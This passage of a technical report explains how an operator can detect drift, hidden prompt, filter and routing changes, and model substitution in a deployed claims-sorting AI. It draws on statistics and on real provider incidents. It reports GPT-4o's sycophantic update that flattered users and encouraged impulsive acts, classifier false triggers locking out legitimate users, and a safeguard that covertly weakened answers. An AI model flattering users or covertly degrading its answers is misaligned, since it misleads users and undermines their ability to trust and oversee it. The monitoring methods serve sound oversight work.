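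Larger changes in the inputs often don't cause more errors, so the index is an unreliable measure of harm. If hail claims rise from 5% to 25% of the total, the PSI for claim type is 0.37, high enough to raise a clear alarm, even if the sorter handles hail perfectly. If battery prices push the share of claims in the highest band of repair bills from 10% to 12%, the PSI is only 0.004, even though the sorter now makes 24 extra mistakes a day. Du Pisanie and colleagues add that the index doesn't show whether the customers have changed or only how they are measured. In their example, a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing, and the extra enquiry makes every customer look riskier.

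Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold on labelled reference data so that the share of cases below it equals the known error rate. They then use the share of new cases below that threshold as their estimate of the new error rate. At the insurer, the model got 5% of the original test claims wrong, so the threshold would be set so that 5% of those claims fall below it. If 8% of this month's claims fall below it, the estimated error rate is 8%.

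This works if low confidence is as strongly associated with mistakes as it was before. Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on the image and language datasets they used, so the method might well show whether the sorter is struggling with hail. It wouldn't reveal anything about the garages, because their invoices look ordinary and the sorter would be as confident as ever. The insurer also needs a model that returns usable confidence scores, but in the audit of an on-device model described in the first section, confident errors looked just like confident correct answers.

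### A test on fraud decisions

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) monitored a simple classifier by combining several weak signals, which may seem safer than relying on one. The public dataset covered 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained the classifier on the first 30 days and monitored it over the next five 30-day windows.

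The monitor used three *proxies*, measurements that stand in for missing labels: the distribution of the classifier's scores, the distributions of 52 input fields and the classifier's uncertainty. Solozobov combined them with the share of labels that had arrived and the age of those labels to produce a score between 0 and 1. A window counted as a detection if drift lowered this combined score by more than 0.05 compared with the same window without drift.

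When Solozobov added random noise to three input fields, the monitor detected the change in all five windows, whether or not the labels were also altered. When Solozobov left the inputs untouched and relabelled a growing share of fraudulent transactions as legitimate, the monitor detected the change in none of them. This relabelling lowered the observed fraud rate from 4.0% to 3.6% in the first window and from 3.4% to 0.2% in the fifth. In the fifth window, the monitor's score was 0.294, the same as without relabelling, while a version of the score that used the true labels fell from 0.167 to 0.008.

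The 0% result illustrates the proof above but adds little evidence, because with the inputs and the classifier fixed, the proxy readings had to match those of the undrifted data exactly. The experiment is also an odd imitation of fraud that evades detection. Criminals who evade a detector make fraudulent transactions look honest, whereas Solozobov relabeled transactions that looked fraudulent as honest, which also changed $P(Y)$.

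The 100% results deserve more scepticism. The noise pushed the PSI of the input fields to at least 12.9, more than 50 times the alarm level of 0.25, so the test is weak evidence about subtle drift. The definition of detection also required an undrifted copy of the same month, which no live operator has. Even without added drift, the score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five windows, largely because the labels became older and scarcer. An operator who saw a low score would therefore have had trouble telling whether drift had caused it.

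Solozobov lists four other kinds of proxy that the experiment didn't include. Customer complaints and outcomes that arrive early could reveal concept drift, because they bring new information. Solozobov also rates disagreement between models as moderately useful for concept drift, but that rating can be right only if at least one of the models has learned from recent outcomes.

### What happened in hospitals

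*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports a study of four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. Performance fell, although nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds. One system estimated the risk that a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient who will need such care than to one who won't, was 0.82 before launch, 0.81 in the first six months, and 0.78 on average after that.

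The model's calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the event occurs, deteriorated sooner than its AUROC. The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when predictions are too extreme. It fell from 1.01 before launch to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen almost no decline in those first six months, while staff were using the predicted risks to decide which patients needed urgent attention.

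The study is also the best argument here for label-free monitoring. Missing inputs and late data tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did. The hospital could measure both immediately, while outcomes for the two slower systems took one to eight weeks to arrive. The close tracking suggests that real drift often leaves some trace in the inputs, unlike the drift in the garage example. But Kopanitsa had no log of actual alarms, so the study shows which alarms would have been late but not which ones staff missed. It also excluded systems whose owners had retrained them or changed their thresholds, which may be the ones where somebody noticed a problem.

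Inputs can also shift without affecting a measure of performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. When COVID-19 arrived, AUROC across the 14 conditions their classifier looked for stayed roughly stable, so an alarm based on AUROC would not have gone off. A monitor that compared images and outputs detected the change, but with a delay. In a separate test, the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients. With 4,000 images in each group, the monitor flagged a 40% increase at the usual 5% significance level, but with 500 images it never flagged anything. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

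*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports a change that counting the model's outputs would have revealed. The hospitals used a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

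### How many labelled claims the insurer needs

Checking a random sample by hand is the only method here that can detect the garage fraud when nobody knows what to look for. It works only if every claim has a known chance of being selected, the checkers judge correctly, and the sampled claims eventually get an outcome.

Suppose the insurer compares the error rate in a reference period, $p_0$, with the rate in a recent period, $p_1$. The number of labelled claims it needs in each period is approximately

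$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The $z$ terms come from the normal distribution. A false-alarm rate of 5% gives $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, and a power of 80% gives $z_\beta = 0.84$. For a rise from 5% to 8%,

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.0736)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}055.$$

At 100 claims a day, the insurer needs 11 days of claims after the fault begins, and the last of those results arrives 30 days later. Detection therefore takes about 41 days, and the fault costs €492,000 in that time. Even then, the comparison misses one such fault in five.

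The threat model's estimate was 37 days because it treated the 5% reference rate as exactly known. A large reference sample makes that assumption nearly true. If the insurer has 10,000 labelled claims from the reference period, it needs only about 670 recent ones, which take seven days to collect, and the delay is again 37 days. If it has to use 1,055 claims from each period instead, it can shorten the delay by checking more claims or by getting outcomes sooner.

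| Claims checked per day | Wait for an outcome | Days to collect 1,055 claims | Detection delay | Harm before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 days | 11 | 41 days | €492,000 |
| 200 | 30 days | 6 | 36 days | €432,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 2 | 32 days | €384,000 |
| 100 | 10 days | 11 | 21 days | €252,000 |
| 200 | 10 days | 6 | 16 days | €192,000 |

Cutting the wait to ten days saves 20 days without any extra checks, whereas checking ten times as many claims saves nine. To shorten the wait, the insurer could ask its assessors to visit the sampled claims first, or phone those customers to ask whether the garage did the work. Judging the claims from the paperwork alone would be faster still, but it would miss the garage fraud for the same reason the sorter does.

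Smaller faults take far longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% requires about 8,150 claims in each period, which means a delay of 112 days. The battery-price fault would take about 88 days to show up in the overall error rate. If the insurer tests electric-car claims separately, it needs only about 15 labelled claims in each period. The hand checks include about three such claims a day, so the delay falls to roughly 35 days, although the formula is only a rough guide for so few claims. The insurer also has to allow for multiple comparisons, because if it tests 20 types of claim at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm each time.

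### Checking every day

The formula assumes the insurer looks at the data once. If it ran a test every week at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%.

*Sequential tests* allow the insurer to look as often as it likes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a version that calculates an upper limit $U_0$ for the reference error rate and a lower limit $L_t$ for the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

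$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the rise that the operator will tolerate. The lower limit is valid at every moment simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that the operator chose in advance. This guarantee needs random labelled samples but no assumption about how the claims change.

That guarantee makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 labelled reference claims and 5% errors, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts $U_0$ at about 9.3% if the operator allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate is higher. A rise to 8% would almost never trigger the alarm, however long it lasted. Tighter bounds exist, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues use one for their method, but the insurer should calculate the limit before relying on such a test.

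Averaging over the whole monitoring period also delays detection. Suppose the sorter runs at 5% errors for 200 days and then at 8%, and the insurer tolerates a rise of one percentage point. The true average doesn't pass 6% until 100 days after the fault began. Restarting the average each month would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the insurer would have to set a stricter level for each month.

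Zhang, Cai and colleagues also reduce the number of hand labels needed by having a second model label a large batch of claims. The operator then uses a small hand-labelled batch to measure and subtract that model's bias. If the second model is poor, the estimate becomes noisier but stays correct on average. The insurer could have a second model label all 2,000 claims a day and correct the result with its 100 hand checks. This might shorten the 11 days of collecting claims, but the 30-day wait would remain, because the correction needs hand labels from the same period.

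### When the system's decisions remove the evidence

For some claims the right answer never arrives, because the sorter's decision prevents anyone from discovering it. When the sorter sends a false invoice to immediate payment, the insurer pays and closes the file without an assessor inspecting the car. When it refers an honest claim to the fraud team, an investigator examines the claim and may well find the mistake. If the insurer relied on these routine outcomes, it would learn about false accusations but rarely about false payments, and the garage fraud would leave the fraud team's success rate unchanged.

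Du Pisanie and colleagues describe checking a credit-scoring model by comparing predicted and actual defaults among approved customers. Rejected applicants have no loans to default on, so this comparison can't identify those who would have repaid.

Rejection can make mistakes look like successes. Suppose the sorter refers 100 claims a day to the fraud team and 30 of them are honest. If ten of the honest claimants withdraw to avoid an investigation, and the insurer records every withdrawal as fraud prevented, it will count 80 correct referrals instead of 70. Kopanitsa describes a similar effect in medicine. A warning can lead doctors to treat a patient early, and if the patient then stays well, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

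A system's early mistakes can also suppress its later output. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute sepsis alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this muting for a newer version of the model that Wong and colleagues studied. Early false alarms led to muting, which hid alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. With muting included, the AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

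To avoid these gaps, the insurer has to sample claims without regard to the sorter's decision and follow each one to an outcome. It can inspect cars after paying, so honest customers don't have to wait. It can also send a few randomly chosen fraud referrals to an ordinary claims handler who doesn't know they were flagged. Some of those claims will be fraudulent and the handler may pay them, which is part of the cost of measuring the error rate.

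The insurer may want to check a larger share of the small fraud pile. If so, it must weight each pile's error rate by that pile's share of all claims. Suppose 70% of claims go to immediate payment with 3.5% errors, 25% go to a handler with 4.2% errors, and 5% go to the fraud team with 30% errors. The overall rate is

$$0.70 \times 3.5\% + 0.25 \times 4.2\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 5.0\%.$$

A plain average of the three rates would give 12.6%.

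Missing documents can make even a well-chosen sample unreliable. Suppose staff drop five of every 100 sampled claims because the documents the checkers need never arrive. If the other 95 have an error rate of 5%, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 4.75% to 9.75%. That five-point range is wider than the three-point rise the insurer is trying to detect, so the insurer should count the missing outcomes separately and have someone pursue them.

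## Hidden changes to prompts, filters, routing and defaults

A hidden change to the prompt, filters, routing or defaults is easier to catch than drift in one respect, because the insurer doesn't have to wait 30 days for the right answers. It can send the system last week's claims again and check whether its answers have changed.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three unrelated changes.

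On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. A dialog in the product explained the change, so it was not strictly hidden, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 after users said they would rather wait.

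On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

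On April 16, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

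| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| March 26 to April 7 | Lower effort and the caching bug | The same users, and anyone who resumed a session after an hour |
| April 7 to 10 | Caching bug | Users who resumed a session after an hour |
| April 10 to 16 | None | Nobody |
| April 16 to 20 | Length limit | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

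A popular product always attracts some complaints, so Anthropic had to notice a rise above the usual level. Because the dates of the changes overlapped, there was no single clear rise. Two users with the same model could have opposite experiences on the same day if only one of them had resumed an old session after a break. Someone who complained in late March might have found the tool improved on April 12 and worse again on April 17.

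The effects were also small when averaged over all sessions. Suppose a tenth of sessions sit idle for an hour, and the bug doubles the share of those that go badly, from 10% to 20%. The overall share rises only from 10% to 11%. A 3% drop is just as hard to see in a test of ordinary size. If a model solves 70% of 500 programming tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so chance will often produce a drop of three points. Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

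Anthropic's staff were not well placed to notice either. Some used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features rather than the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The bug had also passed human and machine code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

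Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately downgrading its models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes "a wave of complaints" after the company quietly rolled out changes to the tool. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. In 2025 it had also written that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

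The post-mortem's explanations of the caching bug and the length limit are consistent with the denial. The lower effort setting is harder to classify. Anthropic chose it knowing that it performed slightly worse, partly for speed and partly to make customers' usage limits last longer. It would be reasonable for a customer to call that a deliberate downgrade, or for the company to call it a choice of default. Outsiders can't check the motive. Missorted claims cost the insurer the same whatever the motive was, so it matters mainly because a party that is hiding a change may also try to evade the tests.

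### Three cases from 2025

The routing error of August 2025, which users noticed first, lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on September 17 in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page.

A separate fault, which began on August 25, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed it on September 2. An automated check for characters from the wrong writing system could have caught it within hours, and the company has since added one to its release process.

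Exposure to the routing error depended on where a customer bought access. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. An operator should therefore send its probes through the same seller and interface as its real work, since a clean result from Vertex AI would not have shown that Anthropic's own API was unaffected.

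OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a bad update to ChatGPT that the company discovered within days. On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. One likely cause was a new training signal that rewarded answers users had given a thumbs-up. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and early usage that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

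Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI overruled them because its formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update was a retrained model rather than an edited prompt, but for a customer it belongs in the same category of the threat model, because the model changed without notice under the same name.

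xAI's chatbot Grok had unauthorised prompt edits twice in 2025. In February, as Fortune (2025) reports, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could read Grok's system prompt, and several of them spotted the line. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that the employee had asked nobody for confirmation and that the company reversed the edit once people pointed it out. He gave no start date in that account, so the detection delay is unknown.

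After the second edit took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software. Users noticed at once because the answers were so odd. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the behaviour stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain it. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed someone who had bypassed its review of prompt changes, but didn't name the person or explain how the bypass worked. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and staff a monitoring team around the clock.

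In February, people found the cause by reading the prompt, though the effect would have been hard to spot in any one answer. Published prompts therefore help an operator, provided the published text is the one in use. The May edit was clumsy enough for anyone to notice, but an edit that made the insurer's sorter slightly more likely to treat injury claims as suspect would be as hard to notice as the February one, and the insurer would have no prompt to read.

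### Requests that go to a different model

The best-documented case of quiet routing to another model in 2026 involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI considered capable enough in cybersecurity to need extra safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers checked for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2, but legitimate work could also trigger the rerouting.

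The policy was public, but users often didn't learn that it had affected them. At first, only the latest test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying customer says the tool suddenly slowed down on February 12 and had a "very different feeling". The customer turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out.

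This rerouting was only partly undisclosed, because OpenAI had published the rule and the logs correctly listed the older model. Still, a customer who didn't open the logs received a weaker model with no warning. An operator can catch this kind of change with very little effort by recording the model name in every reply and raising an alarm when it changes.

Goldman reports a case from June 2026 involving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, described a safeguard against requests for help with frontier AI development. The model would answer such requests, but "interventions" would make the answers less effective without the user knowing. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. By contrast, Anthropic's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity openly moved the user to a less capable model.

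Fortune (2026) described the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but the wording Goldman quotes from the system card suggests that Fable 5 itself gave weakened answers. If so, the safeguard was a hidden policy on answers rather than a hidden reroute, so logging the model name would not have revealed it. People found it by reading the system card. Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that it would give API customers a reason.

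The safeguard also complicates Anthropic's April statement that it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic aimed the safeguard at a narrow set of requests and disclosed it, although in a place where few customers would look. An operator should read such a general assurance as applying only to the incident under discussion.

Even when a model's developer makes a fallback visible, a product built on the model may not show it to users. A customer of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, asked how to tell whether Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8. The reply in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back* was that Cursor had no separate indicator. The average fallback rate is also a poor guide to how often a particular customer will encounter one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded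 a fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks before the launch. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.03%, which covered only the AI-development safeguard, but it suggests that the rate depends heavily on what a customer asks.

Operators can sometimes choose whether a flagged request fails or switches to another model. Through the API, a flagged request to Fable 5 produced a refusal unless the customer had enabled a fallback. For the later Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic turns on automatic switching by default in its own products, but users can turn it off so that the conversation pauses instead. An engineer who enables a fallback to avoid interruptions may turn a visible failure into a silent one. For a system that sorts claims, it would usually be better to let the request fail and pass the claim to a human handler.

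### What providers disclose

*Silent Updates*, published in August 2026 by Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, measures how much customers can learn about such changes from providers. Its scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Together AI.

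The researchers asked 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and links to safety tests, and four more for hosts. A rater answered them from public documents and ordinary API access, recording a quotation and a date for each answer. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average was 16.4. During parts of the study, Meta offered its API only as a preview or through a waiting list, which limited what the rater could check.

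The individual counts are more useful to an operator than the totals:

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Use versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Document a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flag changes that affect safety in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Let an outsider tie the model in use to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
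| Restrict benchmarking in their terms of service | 6 of 9 |

*Silent Updates* says in its text that four of nine providers document behaviour changes in existing models, but the score printed beside it is 3/9. Whichever figure is correct, most changelogs are a poor guide to hidden policy changes, because they cover launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested version by naming a fixed snapshot as the one it evaluated, but customers must still trust that the company is using the same snapshot, prompt and filters today.

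Hosts also introduce differences. By default, Azure applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same model may refuse a request on one and answer it on the other. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision it used for each model.

The restrictions on benchmarking vary in strength. Cohere's terms explicitly mention benchmarking. The other five companies forbid using the service to build competing products, which a lawyer could read broadly enough to cover benchmarking. Together AI, a host, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". An insurer that checks its own sorter is an unlikely target, but it should ask for written permission first.

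One rater scored every provider. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so the rate of agreement between raters is unknown. The zero in the table is more reliable than the other figures because the researchers looked for counterexamples to every zero before accepting it. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a company changes its models more often. The researchers propose rules for when a change should trigger disclosure, but until such rules exist, operators have to find most changes themselves.

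Status pages help a little. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on October 27, began with a notice that listed three affected parts of the API but gave no cause. The insurer can use such a notice to decide when to check its own results more closely, but not to work out what to look for.

### Comparing a system with its own past

The basic method is to send the same probes with the same settings at regular intervals. The insurer should compare each run's answers with those from both the previous run and the reference state. Comparison with the previous run helps to date a sudden change. If the system changes gradually, however, consecutive runs may look the same, and only comparison with the reference state will show how far it has moved.

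Some answers will differ even on a normal day, because language models choose words partly at random. The insurer can reduce this variation by setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero. It should also run the probes for a couple of weeks before relying on them, to learn how many answers change when nothing is wrong.

In the threat model, the host tightens a safety filter, which disrupts injury claims and raises the overall error rate from 5% to 8%. If injury claims are 10% of the total, their error rate must rise from 5% to 35% to produce that increase. A set of 200 old claims with the same mix contains 20 injury claims, and the insurer would expect seven wrong answers among them instead of one. If it raises an alarm when four or more of these 20 answers are wrong, it has about a 96% chance of detecting the fault on any given day. The chance of a false alarm is about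 1.6% a day, or roughly six a year.

The insurer can therefore expect to catch this fault on its first day, whereas the hand checks would take more than a month. This depends on splitting the probes by type of claim, because over all 200 probes the expected number of errors rises only from 10 to 16, which is much harder to tell from chance.

If the insurer sends its 200 claims every day for a week, it learns more precisely how the system treats those claims, but nothing about claims unlike them. A set with no dog bites, for example, won't reveal a filter that reacts only to dog bites. The insurer should keep most of the set fixed for comparison and add claims whenever a new type appears.

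Probes also help distinguish a hidden change from drift. If the sorter starts sending more real claims to the fraud team, either the claims or the system may have changed. The probes haven't changed, so if the sorter also starts treating them differently, someone has altered the system. If it treats them as before, the incoming claims have probably changed, or the fault affects something the probes don't cover.

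### A refusal rate that doubles

A tighter filter often makes a system refuse more requests. Refusals are easy to count, and no one has to know the right answer. The sample-size formula from the hand checks applies here too. Suppose the system normally refuses 2% of the probes, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.04 - 0.02)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.058}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}140.$$

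The insurer needs about 1,140 probes before the change and another 1,140 after it. At 200 probes a day, each set takes six days. If the insurer already has 10,000 reference results, it needs only about 780 new probes.

Providers charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. If each claim takes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost €1, sending all 1,140 probes costs a little over €1. A fault in the filter costs €12,000 a day, so the insurer could afford to send them all every morning.

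It could also count refusals among its 2,000 real claims a day. This costs nothing and would reveal a rise sooner than probes would, because a single day provides enough data. But the rise might come from an unusual batch of claims, so probes are better for finding out whether the system caused it.

The choice of probes matters more than their number. Most ordinary claims are far from the filter's threshold, so a small shift in the threshold won't affect them. Suppose the insurer collects claims that the system refuses about half the time, and a tighter filter raises that to 70%. By the same formula, the insurer would need about 90 probes in each period instead of 1,140.

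Output length is also easy to measure, and it often needs fewer probes than a refusal rate. To detect a fall in average length of half a standard deviation, with the same power and false-alarm rate, the insurer needs about 63 answers in each period. This check would very likely have exposed Claude Code's length limit on its first day. Response time and the number of reasoning tokens could have exposed the lower effort setting. That change would have looked like an improvement on an ordinary dashboard because answers arrived sooner, so the insurer should investigate unexplained improvements too.

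### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024), the best-known study of this kind, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and gave shorter replies to them. Many readers concluded that the model had become less intelligent.

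Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability. An early version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that couldn't do the task would still score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "composite". They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual guess to the other. The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that added composite numbers, and 51% is about what random guessing would score.

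The reply is right about ability, but a program that depended on the old behaviour would break either way. The insurer should include claims from all three piles in its probes. If every claim in the probes belonged in the immediate payment pile, a sorter that had started to put everything there would get a perfect score. When the probes raise an alarm, the insurer should also check whether the new answers are worse, since a provider's changes are sometimes improvements.

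### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Recent methods examine the probabilities behind a model's answers. Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly send a short prompt, request a single token of output, and average the log probability of each candidate token. They test whether these averages differ from those of an earlier period. Averaging is necessary because the values vary slightly between requests, even when the model is unchanged.

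The test detected changes as small as one step of further training and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It was also more sensitive, because a small change can shift many probabilities slightly without altering the chosen word. Its main limitation is that many APIs don't return probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), also by Chauvin and colleagues, avoids that requirement, since the tester needs to see only the output. The method uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two different tokens are almost tied as the most probable next one. At a low temperature, a model normally chooses the same token nearly every time, but on a border input it switches between the two, and a tiny change in the model can alter how often each appears. Chauvin and colleagues report that the method performs as well as the best tests that use probabilities, at about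 a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. They found border inputs easily for models that answer directly, but the method suits reasoning models less well because these write a long chain of thought before the answer.

Low cost matters most to an auditor who wants to check hundreds of models every hour. The insurer could already afford its probes, so it would gain mainly from the greater sensitivity. But the test may also raise an alarm when a host moves its model to a new type of chip, which may change the probabilities slightly without changing how any claim is sorted. The insurer could respond to an alarm by running the 200 claims again that day and alerting staff only if those answers have changed too.

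A test with a short prompt also can't reveal a filter that reacts only to certain subjects, and it can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If the routing is sticky, as Anthropic's was, 200 probes in one session may all go to the same server and reveal little more than one probe would. The insurer should spread its probes over separate sessions and examine unusual individual answers as well as averages.

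For the faults described above, the best check varies a great deal:

| Change | A check that would probably reveal it | A check that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's lower effort | Reasoning tokens per task; response time | Refusal rate |
| Claude Code's caching bug | A scripted session that pauses for over an hour and then resumes | Any single-question probe |
| Claude Code's length limit | Output length | Model name in the reply |
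| Anthropic's routing error | Many probes in separate sessions | One session a day |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Probes in which a user seeks approval for a bad plan | Tests of mathematics and coding |
| Grok's edit of May 2025 | A person reading a few answers | Response time |
| Rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex | Model name in the reply | Probes that have nothing to do with security |

The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 doesn't fit in this table because it was present from the day the model went on sale. A customer who sent it the same request about AI development twice that day would have compared two weakened answers. Comparing a system with its own past can't reveal a fault that was already there when the insurer recorded its reference state. To find such a fault, the insurer has to compare the system with something else, such as a copy of the model that the insurer runs itself.

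## Model substitution and the tests that detect it

The insurer's host claims to run a model whose weights are public, so the insurer can download them, run its own copy and compare the answers. It has reason to check, because a host that charges for one model can make more money by secretly running a cheaper one.

That difference can be tiny for any one customer. At 1,000 tokens a claim and €1 per million tokens, the insurer pays about €2 a day, so its host can't save more than that by substituting the model. In the threat model, the insurer loses €8,000 a day. A host would have to cheat many customers to make substitution worthwhile, and it would probably not know how much harm it was doing to the insurer.

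### Forms of substitution

A host can answer every request with a smaller model, an older release or a model from another developer. It can also keep the named model but round its weights from 16 bits to eight or four, which is called quantisation. Whether rounding counts as substitution depends on what the host promised, and most hosts don't publish the precision they use.

Substitution is harder to detect if the host uses the cheaper model for only a fraction $\rho$ of requests. The customer then receives answers from the mixture

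$$Q = (1-\rho)P + \rho R,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of answers from the claimed model and $R$ is the distribution from the substitute. Complete substitution means $\rho = 1$.

In the threat model, a smaller model raises the sorter's error rate from 5% to 7%. By the sample-size formula used for drift, the insurer would need about 2,200 labelled claims in each period to detect this. At 100 hand checks a day, collecting the recent claims would take 22 days, and the last results would arrive 30 days later, so detection would take 52 days. If the host used the smaller model for only 10% of claims, the error rate would rise to 5.2%. Detecting that would require about 190,000 labelled claims in each period, which would take more than five years of hand checks. The tests below therefore check for differences in the text of the answers instead of counting mistakes.

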